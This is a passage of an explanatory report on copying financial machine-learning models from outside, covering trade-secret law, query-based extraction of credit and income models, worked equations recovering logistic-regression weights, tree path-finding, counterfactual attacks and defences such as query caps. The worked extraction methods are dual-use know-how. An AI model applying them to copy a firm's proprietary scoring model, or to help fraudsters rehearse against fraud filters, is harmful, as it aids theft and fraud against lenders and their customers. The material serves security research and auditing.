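# Copying fintech AI models from outside: model extraction, scraping, reverse engineering and the contracts that forbid them

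## Which fintech models can be copied from outside, and what the law protects

Financial firms use statistical and machine-learning models to decide who gets credit, what an insurance policy costs, what a house is worth, which payments to block and at what price to trade. Model extraction means building a working copy of such a model from its outputs, without access to its code or its parameters (the numbers set by training). The copier repeatedly sends the model an input and records the output. Each input and its output make up one query. Some models return their outputs through a prediction API, which lets another program submit an input and receive a score, price or decision. The outputs of other models appear on a web page, in a letter of refusal or in a market.

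Trade secret law in the United States and the European Union protects a firm against theft and breach of confidence, but it usually lets an outsider study a product and work out how it functions. Firms therefore forbid such study by contract, and most disputes in this field involve a contract.

### What five kinds of system show an outsider

A credit score ranks borrowers by the risk that they will not repay. FICO, whose scores most US lenders use, publishes the weights of five categories: payment history 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, new credit 10% and credit mix 10%. The score comes with reason codes, which are standard short statements of why it is not higher. FICO lists them in order of their effect on that person's score.

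US rules also require a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires those reasons to match factors the lender actually scored and describes one acceptable way to choose them. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for applicants who only just passed, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. A notice with four reasons therefore shows that the applicant's shortfall on each of those factors is at least as large as on any factor left out. One notice reveals little about the lender's points table, and the lender need not disclose the direction of a factor's effect ("length of residence" is enough). Thousands of notices, each paired with the credit file that produced it, would narrow the possibilities considerably.

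That last condition is hard for a copier to meet, because an outsider cannot set the contents of a credit file at will and may not know everything in it. Disclosure law is changing this somewhat. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used in denying them a loan or a new account.

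Insurance pricing is far more open to copying, because the person asking for a quote fills in the form. For *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues sent 7,680 queries to a popular Italian car-insurance comparison site over two weeks in January 2024. They invented drivers and compared pairs that differed in a single attribute, so that any gap in price measured the effect of that attribute. For the cheapest offer, drivers born in Morocco were quoted a median of €125 more than otherwise identical drivers born in Milan, while the median difference between women and men was zero. When the researchers sent the same profile twice, the two prices were within €5 of each other 98% of the time. This consistency helps a copier as much as an auditor, because little noise obscures the pricing rule. Missing offers were also informative, since one insurance product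 appeared in the results for every profile and another for only 6% of them.

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates the value of a home. The property website Zillow publishes estimates from the best-known American AVM, the Zestimate, for free. According to *What is a Zestimate?*, Zillow runs a neural network on tax records, listings from estate agents' shared databases and details that owners submit. It displays values for more than 110 million homes and updates them several times a week. Beside each estimate, an outsider can often see a range of likely sale prices, up to ten years of past estimates and many of the inputs, such as floor area and number of bedrooms. An owner who corrects the facts about a house can also see whether the estimate changes, which is like changing one input and querying the model again.

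Fraud models reveal much less. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes how the payments company scores each payment's risk in real time using hundreds of factors, including data from other businesses on its network. The merchant may learn that Stripe suspected fraud, but Stripe tells merchants to present the refusal to the customer exactly as they would a decline for an unknown reason. A person testing stolen cards therefore sees only whether a payment succeeded, and cannot distinguish a fraud block from other refusals.

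A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a security, and earns the difference between its buying and selling prices. Many market makers set those prices by algorithm. Anyone watching the market can see the prices, and anyone who trades can also see how they move in response. Querying the algorithm this way costs money because each query is a trade, but a trader who understands the response may recover the cost and more.

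### Extraction, scraping and reverse engineering

Taking the model file is ordinary theft, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) separates it from extraction for that reason. An extractor works without access to the model file, gathering or inventing inputs, collecting the model's answers and training a new model on them. The new model need not have the same internal design as the original. Engineers call training one model on another's outputs distillation, and it is routine when the original model's owner agrees.

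Scraping is the automated collection of information from a website or app, usually in bulk. A scraper may want only a model's answers. Somebody who scraped every Zillow estimate would have a table that was out of date within days and couldn't be used alone to value a house missing from it, whereas an extracted model could value that house. Scraping and model extraction often overlap because scraped answers make good training data, but scraping can harm a firm even when nobody has tried to copy its model.

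Reverse engineering works backward from a finished product to how its maker built it or how it behaves. In a broad sense, the term covers extraction, but in financial disputes it often concerns a product that a customer holds or uses under a contract. Unlike a stranger with a web browser, such a customer may have software to examine, manuals to read and years of its own queries on file. The customer has also made promises in the contract that a stranger may not have made.

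### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often it is right, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original. Suppose a lender's model predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay. Once all the outcomes are known, the model turns out to have been right about 80 applicants and wrong about 20.

One copy of a model can be more accurate than another but less faithful to the original. Suppose a lender's model judges 100 applicants and gets 20 wrong. A rival's first copy gives the same answer as the original for 98 of them. In the other two cases, it corrects one of the lender's mistakes and makes one of its own, so its fidelity (how often it agrees with the original) is 98% and its accuracy is 80%. A second copy corrects 15 of the lender's 20 mistakes but errs on 5 applicants whom the lender judged correctly. Its accuracy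 is 90%, but its fidelity is only 80%, because it agrees with the original only on the 75 applicants both got right and the 5 both got wrong. A copy that made no mistakes would also have a fidelity of 80%.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes fidelity from accuracy. Let *M*(*x*) be the original's answer to input *x*, *C*(*x*) the copy's answer and *y* the true answer. Fidelity is the probability that *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*), and accuracy is the probability that *C*(*x*) = *y*, each measured over a chosen population of inputs. A copy may match a credit model on nearly all ordinary applicants but diverge on people with unusual files, so a fidelity figure means little without knowing which applicants were tested.

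Functional equivalence, at the far end of the scale, means that the copy and the original agree on every possible input. Even then, their parameters can differ. In a common type of neural network, doubling the weights and constant term feeding a unit and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the answers unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that queries alone can never identify the original's exact parameters. An owner who wants to prove copying therefore cannot count on finding its own parameters in the rival's file, and may have to argue from how the two models behave.

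They also prove that some networks are hard to copy. A small network can output zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so a copier must try almost every possible input to find the exceptions. With 256 possible values per input, copying a two-layer network just 12 units wide can take more than four billion queries. This is a worst case constructed for the proof. A fraud rule that fires on one rare combination of card, country and merchant is closer to it than a credit score that rises steadily as debts fall.

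### Who copies, and why

Copying a model appeals to rivals because it is cheaper than building one. Jagielski and colleagues note that finding a good design for a model often costs more than training the final version, and that collecting the training data adds to the expense. A copier avoids much of this. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the research organisation RAND, puts the price of a copy at a fraction of the original's. In lending, copying also saves time. A lender that builds its own model must wait months or years to learn which borrowers default, whereas a copier can obtain an established lender's judgements as fast as it can send queries. Such a rival wants an accurate model and has no reason to reproduce the original's mistakes.

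*RADEP* (2025), a paper on defences against extraction, lists avoiding continuing API charges as a motive for customers to copy a model. A bank that has bought scores for years already holds a large set of inputs and the scores returned for them, and it may have tuned its own cut-offs and pricing to those scores. It would then care about fidelity, because even a more accurate replacement would disrupt those cut-offs and prices if it ranked borrowers differently.

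Fraudsters need the copy for practice, because each failed attempt against a live system risks exposure. They can test a copy on their own machine as often as they like, and RAND compares stolen models to training ranges. Fidelity again matters most, especially near the line between approval and refusal, because a payment that passes an unfaithful copy may still fail against the original.

Researchers use many of the same techniques to check for bias. Rondina and colleagues scraped quotes from a comparison site through a changing set of internet addresses. When the site blocked automated collection, they dropped some of the planned profiles and entered others by hand. In the site's logs, their work might have looked much like a competitor's. Some audits avoid this problem by using prices that are already public. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) analysed quoted premiums from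 34 Illinois car insurers and found that they were $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly minority postal areas than in white areas of comparable risk. The data covered areas rather than individual drivers, and the paper presents the result as an illustration of its method, not as a verdict on any one insurer.

An audit does not have to yield a copy of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that measure bias while restricting what else they reveal, and shows that rebuilding the model from them would be computationally hard under standard assumptions in computer science. Where such a method is available, an owner has a weaker case for objecting that an audit would expose the model.

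### Trade secrets and lawful reverse engineering

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and whose holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The US federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers formulas, methods, programs and compilations. It excludes information that competitors generally know or could readily work out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets much the same test.

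Reasonable measures are the precautions expected of a firm that wants to keep information secret, such as passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees may see the code. For AI systems, the law firm Steptoe recommends capping query volume, filtering outputs and keeping logs. These controls hinder copying and help show that the owner intended secrecy.

A lender's code, model parameters and training data can easily meet this definition. The model's answers are a harder case, because the lender gives them to anyone who applies. Steptoe describes a lawsuit in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, alleged that a competitor had asked its assistant more than 600 carefully chosen questions in order to build an imitation. OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but made no trade secret claim. Steptoe suggests this was because users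 can observe a model's answers and overall behaviour.

Besides secrecy, the owner must show that the other side obtained, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully, usually by proving improper means. The federal statute lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as improper means, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery.

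The classic illustration is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974). A chemical company, Harshaw, spent more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation, which nobody else had managed. Former employees who had signed confidentiality agreements formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which grew its own 17-inch crystal within about eight months of its founding. A trial court barred them from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw's owner claimed, and the Supreme Court held that federal patent law did not displace the state trade secret law behind that order. But the Court also said that trade secret law does not protect against a competitor who succeeds by "starting with the known product and working backward". If Bicron had bought a crystal and worked out from it how Harshaw grew it, Harshaw would have had no trade secret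 claim.

Liability depends on how the copier actually obtained the secret. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* advises prosecutors that a defendant who stole a secret has no defense in showing that reverse engineering would have produced it anyway. The line between proper and improper means is not always clear for models that answer over the internet. Typing one's own details into a quote form is plainly fair, but inventing thousands of drivers to copy the model behind it is harder to classify, because misrepresentation is on the list of improper means.

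Under the EU directive, a person may observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty restricts them from acquiring the secret. Under its preamble, reverse engineering is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though national or EU law may limit such agreements. The American exclusion of reverse engineering has no such exception for contracts. The directive also shields people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, which could matter to a researcher who uncovers illegal discrimination.

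A firm that shows its model's answers to outsiders therefore has good reason to restrict their use by contract as well. Steptoe advises developers to name the forbidden conduct in their terms, including model extraction, scraping and bulk harvesting of outputs. Three kinds of ban recur in the financial disputes. A reverse-engineering ban forbids users to work out how a product, score or model functions. A ban on automated access forbids them to collect pages or answers with a program, whatever the purpose. A competing-product ban forbids them to build or train a rival product with what the service provides, even if they never learn how the original works.

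## The BigML and Amazon experiments: copying a credit model by querying it

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models hosted by two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML, using only the answers the services returned to ordinary users. Most later research on model extraction builds on their methods.

BigML and Amazon both trained models on tables of data that customers uploaded, and users could then query those models through a prediction API. BigML also let its customers charge other people for each query. Charging per query works only while the model stays secret, since a user who can rebuild it after a thousand queries has no reason to pay for more.

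The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts on public data and attacked them through the ordinary interface, so no company lost a model. They told the affected services about the results in February 2016. The target on BigML was a decision tree trained on German Credit, a public table of 1,000 borrowers classed as good or bad risks. One of the targets on Amazon predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was trained on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. This income model resembles a credit model in form, since both take a row of personal facts and return a yes or no.

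Copying the German Credit tree took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. Copying the income model took 1,485 queries, two and a half minutes and $0.15 in fees. Each copy matched its original on every test input.

Both attacks exploited the confidence values that the services returned with their answers. A confidence value is typically the probability that the model assigns to its answer. BigML reported it to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits.

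### Solving for a logistic regression

Amazon's models were logistic regressions, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each feature of the applicant by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Written with **w** for the list of weights and **x** for the list of features, the conversion is

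*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + *b*)).

Anyone who knows *p* can undo the conversion:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + *b*.

The copier can calculate the left side from the reply, and the only unknowns on the right are the weights and the constant, so each query gives one linear equation. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others.

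Suppose a lender estimates the probability of repayment from income, in thousands of dollars, and credit utilisation, the share of a person's credit limits in use (from 0 to 1). The hidden weights are 0.04 for income and −3 for utilisation, and the constant is −1. A copier who doesn't know these three numbers sends three queries.

| Income, utilisation | Probability returned | log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
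|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.269 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| 50, 0 | 0.731 | 1 | 50*w*₁ + *b* = 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.018 | −4 | *w*₂ + *b* = −4 |

The first row gives the constant. Substituting it into the second gives *w*₁ = 2/50 = 0.04, and substituting it into the third gives *w*₂ = −3. The logarithms in the table come from unrounded probabilities, but even the three decimals shown would give all three numbers to within 0.05%.

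If the lender rounds its replies to two decimals, the copier sees 0.27, 0.73 and 0.02 and recovers something slightly different.

| | Hidden value | Recovered from two decimals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on income | 0.04 | 0.0398 | 0.5% |
| Weight on utilisation | −3 | −2.897 | 3.4% |
| Constant | −1 | −0.995 | 0.5% |

The weight on utilisation has the largest error because it depends on the reply closest to zero. Near zero, a small change in probability produces a large change in its logarithm, so rounding 0.018 up to 0.02 causes a much larger error than rounding 0.269 up to 0.27. If the lender approves anyone whose probability reaches 0.5, an applicant using half of their credit needs an income of $62,500. The copy would require only about $61,400, so it would approve applicants with incomes between those figures whom the lender would reject.

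A careful copier can correct most of this error. Replacing the third query with one for an income of $100,000 and full utilisation returns exactly 0.50 and reduces the error in the utilisation weight to 0.5%. More generally, rounding errors partly cancel when the copier adds queries that return probabilities in the middle of the range.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack offline on logistic regressions trained on each of their two-class data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies always predicted the same class as the originals, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends on how many features the model has and not on the amount of training data, so a lender's model trained on ten million loans would be as easy to copy as one trained on a thousand.

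Amazon's service complicated the algebra by transforming the inputs first. It turned each category, such as a type of job, into its own yes-or-no feature. It also split each numerical feature into bands holding equal shares of the training data and gave each band its own weight. A traditional credit scorecard also assigns fixed points to each band of each factor, so the income model is a better stand-in for a lender's model than its subject suggests.

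The researchers had to find the edges of the bands before they could solve for the weights, so they moved one feature through its range and looked for the values at which the returned probability jumped. Solving for the weights was then easy because Amazon's service set all of a feature's bands to zero when a query left that feature blank. A query that stated only a person's age therefore produced an equation with one unknown weight besides the constant. The total of 1,485 queries includes the search for the edges. The edges also reveal information about the private training data, because a known share of the people in it fell below each one.

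A neural network's parameters can't be solved for directly in this way, but a computer can search for parameters that reproduce the replies. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, trained on a version of the census data with five possible answers, 2,225 queries produced a copy with 98.7% fidelity, and 11,125 queries raised that to 99.96%.

### Finding the branches of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the loan runs for more than 45 months, and each result determines the next test. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the answer and its confidence value. Every query that reaches the same leaf returns the same confidence value, so there is no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence value to identify the leaf. If two queries return "bad risk, 0.71384", they have very probably reached the same one.

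If a 24-month loan produces this fingerprint and an otherwise identical 60-month loan produces another, the tree must split loans by length somewhere between 24 and 60 months. The copier tries 42 months. If the original fingerprint returns, the split is above 42, and the next query tries 51. Six queries locate the split to the month. Repeating the search for every feature yields all the conditions that lead to that leaf, and a value just beyond any of the splits leads to a leaf the copier has not yet seen. The process, which the researchers called path-finding, stops when no unexplored leaves remain.

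The German Credit tree had 26 leaves, and this method needed 1,722 queries to recover every path. A second version did the same with 1,150 by submitting incomplete forms, which BigML accepted. A blank form stops at the tree's first question, and the service returns a confidence value for that point. The copier then fills in one field at a time, and the field that changes the reply is the one used in the first question. Working down the tree this way reduced queries most on large trees. For one that predicted a US state from tax records, the number fell from 101,057 to 29,609.

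Path-finding can produce an inaccurate copy when leaves share a fingerprint. Two leaves of the German Credit tree shared one, but this didn't harm the copy. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct fingerprints, and the basic method reached 92% fidelity on ordinary records. The version using incomplete forms still copied that tree perfectly.

The researchers also had help from BigML's public gallery, which listed the number of features, their types and their ranges. The attack took 1,150 queries, more than the 1,000 borrowers in the training data, so copying this tree had little advantage over collecting the loan records. The advantage would grow with the amount of training data, because the number of queries path-finding needs depends on the size of the tree.

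Since then, researchers have worked less on copying decision trees than on copying neural networks. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper on stealing trees through leaks in secure hardware, counts only a few later query-based attacks on them. One of these drops some of the assumptions made in the 2016 work, but it needs more queries and is only slightly more accurate.

### Rounding or withholding the confidence value

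The obvious defence is for the service to return less information with each answer. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on equation-solving attacks against models with several possible answers. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attacks, but the copies were still far better than any the researchers could train with the same number of queries using answers without probabilities.

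Rounding the confidence value protected trees better, because it makes different leaves look alike. For most trees that sort people or things into classes, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined path-finding. It had no effect on attacks against trees that predict an amount, because the amount itself identifies the leaf. A tree that estimates house prices or sets interest rates would belong to this group.

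An owner can also withhold confidence values entirely and return only "approve" or "refuse". The copier must then train a new model on the answers, an approach known as retraining, and the outcome depends heavily on which questions the copier asks. Random inputs waste most of the budget on clear-cut cases. The best of the methods in the 2016 paper, adaptive retraining, works in rounds:

1. Send some random inputs and train a first copy on the answers.
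2. Find inputs about which that copy is least certain, which lie near its line between approval and refusal.
3. Send those inputs to the original, add its answers to the training data and train the copy again.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In the two-feature example, a rough copy might put the income cut-off at $61,400 for someone using half their credit. Queries near that figure would return a refusal at $62,000 and an approval at $63,000, so the next copy would put the cut-off between those two incomes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes how later researchers developed this link between extraction and active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling.

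With the probabilities hidden, adaptive retraining needed an average of 827 queries to copy a two-class logistic regression with more than 99% fidelity. Equation solving, which uses the probabilities, had needed 41, so hiding them meant that copying took about twenty times as many queries and left a small error. An older method, which precisely locates the dividing line between the classes along each feature in turn, needed about 2,050. Hiding the probabilities protected neural networks much better. Copying them with 99.2% fidelity took an average of 108,200 queries, and choosing the queries cleverly barely helped.

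Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy decision trees from answers without confidence scores, and they expected retraining to work badly on trees. They also suspected, but did not test, that models combining many trees would be harder to copy than single trees.

### How explanations speed up extraction

A reply that includes an explanation can carry far more information than the answer alone. The most revealing kind of explanation is a gradient, which lists how quickly the model's output changes as each feature changes. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that a single gradient can expose a whole logistic regression. At any input, the gradient equals the weights multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). For the applicant with an income of $50,000 and no utilisation, *p* is 0.731 and the gradient is about (0.00786, −0.590). Dividing the gradient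 by 0.731 × 0.269 gives the weights, 0.04 and −3, and the constant can then be calculated from the probability. This takes one query instead of three, and for a model with 100 features it would take one instead of 101.

For more complex models, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its answers. In recognising handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference. The tests used images and assumed a hypothetical service that returned gradients.

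A refused borrower is more likely to receive a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal, such as "You would have been approved with a utilisation of 33%". This gives the copier a point on the line between approval and refusal, which adaptive retraining must use many queries to search for.

One counterfactual may be enough to copy a model that separates approvals from refusals with a straight line. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves this for mathematically smooth distance measures, such as ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the example lender refuses an applicant with an income of $50,000 and a utilisation of 0.5. The counterfactual, the nearest point at which it would approve, has an income of $50,002.22 and a utilisation of 0.3334. The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, so the two changes,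 +0.00222 (in thousands of dollars) and −0.1666, are in the same proportion as the hidden weights. That proportion and the counterfactual point determine the line, and therefore every decision the lender would make.

The trick is fragile. If a lender rounded the advice to "$50,000 and 33%", the change in income would disappear, and the copier couldn't use it to work out the weight on income. Many practical systems are also designed to suggest changing as few features as possible. The distance measure this requires isn't smooth, so a copier needs more queries. The same paper finds that counterfactuals with a known safety margin, which stay valid if the applicant's details shift a little, double the number of queries required.

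Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to train copies on counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict default among 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users, then queried it to train the copies. Each query returned a prediction and one counterfactual. The copy's fidelity was about 97% after 100 queries and above 98% after 1,000. A copy trained on 4,948 predictions without counterfactuals reached 88.5%.

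That comparison probably overstates the benefit of counterfactuals. About 78% of the cardholders in this data set did not default, and the copy trained without counterfactuals was right 77.86% of the time, which is what a model would score by predicting that nobody defaults. On the census data its accuracy was 76.06%, also almost exactly the share of people in the larger group. If the copy did give everyone the same answer, its fidelity of 88.5% measures only how often the original gave that answer, and a copier could have matched it without sending a query. Aïvodji and colleagues note the underlying problem, which is that ordinary queries mostly return the common answer, whereas a counterfactual always supplies an example with the other answer.

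Fidelity also depended on what the copier knew about the population. With 1,000 queries on the census data, it was 94% to 95% when the copier could send real records from the same source, and about 93% when the copier knew only how common each value of each feature was. When the copier invented people at random, fidelity was 84% to 86%, only a few points above the 81% for the copy without counterfactuals. *DualCF* (2022) refined the method by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual, so the training examples sit close to the line on both sides.

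*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes a method that produces exact copies. It treats all possible applicants as a box with one dimension per feature. It queries the model for the decision at the centre of the box and for the nearest counterfactual inside it. Any feature that differs between the two points reveals a threshold in the model, so the method cuts the box there and repeats the procedure in each part. When a part contains no counterfactual, everyone in it receives the same decision. Once this is true of every part, the copier can be certain that the copy and the original agree on every possible input.

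They applied this to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The data came from COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida. Copying forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly took 74 to 148 queries on average. Retraining methods with 3,000 queries reached 98% to 100% fidelity but could not guarantee a match. The 2016 suspicion that combinations of trees would resist copying is therefore wrong when nearest counterfactuals are available. On single trees, including ones trained on German Credit and on credit card defaults, the method usually needed far fewer queries than path-finding, though its advantage shrank for large trees with many features.

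COMPAS was an easy case, with only five features. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with (*n*/*p*)^*p*, where *n* is the number of thresholds in the model and *p* the number of features they involve. Fifty thresholds spread over two features give 25² = 625, but spread over ten features they give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Real models rarely come close to the worst case, but a credit model with dozens of features would still be a much harder test than the one Khouna and colleagues ran on forests. The attack also assumes that the service finds the true nearest counterfactual within whatever box the copier specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed explanation services rarely do this.

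### Current results on boosted trees and other tabular models

Magara and colleagues published the most recent broad test in November 2026. They copied five kinds of model on six public data sets, with a limit of 1,000 queries for five of the sets and 100 for the smallest. Their method starts with a few real examples and a sample of similar records. It combines features from different examples to reach inputs the originals don't cover. Then it takes pairs of examples with opposite answers and repeatedly halves the distance between them to get close to the boundary where the model's answer changes.

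On the census income data, fidelity ranged from 71% for a decision tree to 90% for naive Bayes, a simple probability model. It was 86% for logistic regression and just under 88% for a random forest. These results are weak compared with the exact copy of an income model that Tramèr and colleagues obtained with 1,485 queries. The newer method trains on the answers and uses the probabilities only to choose some of its questions, so it discards information that equation solving relies on. A copy that always named the most common class would probably agree with the original more often than the decision tree's 71%, since about three-quarters of the people in this data set belong to that class.

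In the same experiments, Magara and colleagues gave the copier rankings of the features that had most influenced each answer, produced by two common explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, and let it vary those features first. On average, the rankings were no better than choosing features at random (the difference for SHAP was −0.16 percentage points). LIME also reveals the bands it divides each numerical feature into, and knowing their edges raised fidelity by as much as 41 points. But those edges are quartiles of some background data, and copiers who calculated quartiles from their own records did equally well. A list of reason codes resembles the rankings in this test, so it may be of little use for choosing the next query. The experiments did not address whether thousands of such lists would help a copier work out the weights directly.

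There is much less evidence on boosted trees, although they are often used for financial data. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 13 studies that used explanations for extraction, and only one lists boosted trees among its targets. That study concerned cybersecurity data and found that counterfactuals improved the copies, but the review doesn't give its fidelity or query count. Khouna and colleagues include boosted trees in their theory but not in their experiments.

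Such a model should be harder to copy if its trees are deeper. If each tree uses only one feature, the model's total is a sum of separate contributions, as in a scorecard. A copier who saw precise probabilities could recover each contribution by varying one feature across its range while holding the others fixed. With deeper trees, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, so the number of combinations to check grows quickly.

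*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used lending data to simulate a copier who collected up to 2,000 answers from a model and trained a new copy after every 50. Explanations designed to reveal less about the model protected it better than standard ones on German Credit and on a data set from FICO, but the advantage was less clear on a third set of loans.

Comparing query counts across these papers is risky because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, they differ in how precise the replies were, what data the copier began with and which kind of model the copier trained. A single request for an explanation may also make the service run its model many times, and some authors count that as one query. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity at every stage of the attack, so that readers can compare methods at the same number of queries.

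### From the laboratory to a live lender

In nearly all of these experiments, the copier could set the value of every feature. Tramèr and colleagues also considered services that transform the inputs first, but a consumer lender limits the copier's control much more. The applicant supplies a name, an address and perhaps an income, and the lender fetches most of the remaining features from a credit bureau. In the two-feature example, the copier could claim an income of $50,000 but couldn't choose a utilisation of 0 or 1.

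A copier could still learn part of the model. If a lender returned precise probabilities, two applications from the same person with different stated incomes would reveal the weight on income, because the rest of the file is the same in both and cancels when the copier subtracts one equation from the other. The same would hold for loan length or purpose. The weights on bureau data would stay hidden unless the copier had many people's files to compare. A lender that checked stated incomes against payslips would keep the income weight hidden too.

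Each application must also be made in a person's name. Path-finding might submit the same applicant dozens of times with the loan length changed by a few months, which would look odd to any lender that matches applications by name. Inventing applicants would require false identities, and trade secret law lists such misrepresentation among improper means. Recruiting real people avoids that problem, but their files may leave whole regions of the model unexplored. Magara and colleagues measured a similar effect on data about crops and handwritten digits. When the copier's starting examples covered only some of the classes, average fidelity fell by 9 percentage points under a moderate restriction and 20 under a severe one.

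A lender's reply usually reveals much less than Amazon's. An applicant learns the decision and, if approved, the terms. Where the interest rate rises with estimated risk, it serves as a coarsely rounded probability, but a refused applicant gets no rate. Explanations of the decision may reveal more, depending on what the law requires the lender to disclose.

The expense and effort of each query matter even more. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction. If a loan application took ten minutes to complete, the 1,150 queries for the German Credit tree would take about 190 hours. In the United States, a formal application also usually leaves an enquiry on the person's credit file, and recent enquiries count toward the new-credit part of a FICO score. Repeated applications through one person would therefore change an input that the copier was trying to hold constant.

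Slow querying in turn makes it more likely that the lender will retrain its model before the copier finishes. The target models in these experiments stayed fixed, as models usually do during a ten-minute attack. At 20 applications a day, 1,150 queries take 58 days. Suppose the example lender updates its model after the copier's second query and lowers the constant from −1 to −1.2. The third reply then yields −4.2 instead of −4, and the copier calculates a utilisation weight of −3.2, when the true weight is still −3. More queries would expose the inconsistency, but the model might change again while the copier is making them.

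These obstacles protect a lender from people posing as borrowers, but they do much less to protect a company that sells scores to other businesses. A bank that buys scores through a prediction API may supply the features itself, send thousands of genuine applicants' records a day and receive a precise number for each. Its queries are cheap and it needs no false identities, so a ban in its contract may be the main thing stopping it from copying the model.

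## Defence experiments: detecting and slowing extraction of a scoring model

A company that sells credit scores through a prediction API can cap the number of queries, return less detail with each answer, add noise to the answers, watch for suspicious query patterns, or plant marks that would later identify a copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts these defences by timing into those that hinder copying, those that detect it as the queries arrive, and those that help to show afterwards that a suspect model derives from the original. Researchers have tested most of them on models that recognise images or process text, so conclusions about credit scoring are partly inference.

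### Limiting queries

RAND rates extraction as relatively easy when the owner has set no access controls or query limits. But a useful limit is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy logistic regressions and 1,150 to copy the German Credit decision tree, and even a small lender may score that many applicants in a month.

*OML* (2024), a paper on distributing AI models without losing control of them, gives a formula for the cap. To stop a copier from learning a model to within an error *ε*, the owner must release fewer than

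*c*(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

answers. Here *d* measures the model's complexity, *δ* is the chance that the copier fails anyway, and *c* is a constant that the theorem leaves open. With *d* = 10 and *δ* = 0.05, the cap is about 5,200*c* for an error of 5% and 130,000*c* for an error of 1%. An owner who objects only to very faithful copies can therefore allow 25 times as many answers. But the formula assumes that the copier gets answers about randomly drawn inputs. A copier who chooses the inputs and sees exact probabilities needs only 11 queries for a logistic regression with ten features, so a cap set this way could be far too generous.

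A copier can also spread its queries over many accounts. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) considers making every customer pay in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make extra accounts expensive but would also shut out customers who can't afford it. Companies that sell scores to lenders have less trouble with false accounts, because they normally sign a contract with each customer. Their problem is that any query cap low enough to protect the model would be too low for a large bank's legitimate business.

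Another defence makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. In the scheme from *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), the puzzle gets harder as the query reveals more about the model. This raised the computing effort of extraction by up to 100 times, while ordinary users' effort at most doubled. A copier who sent only ordinary applicants' records would presumably need about as much computing per query as an ordinary user.

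### Returning less information

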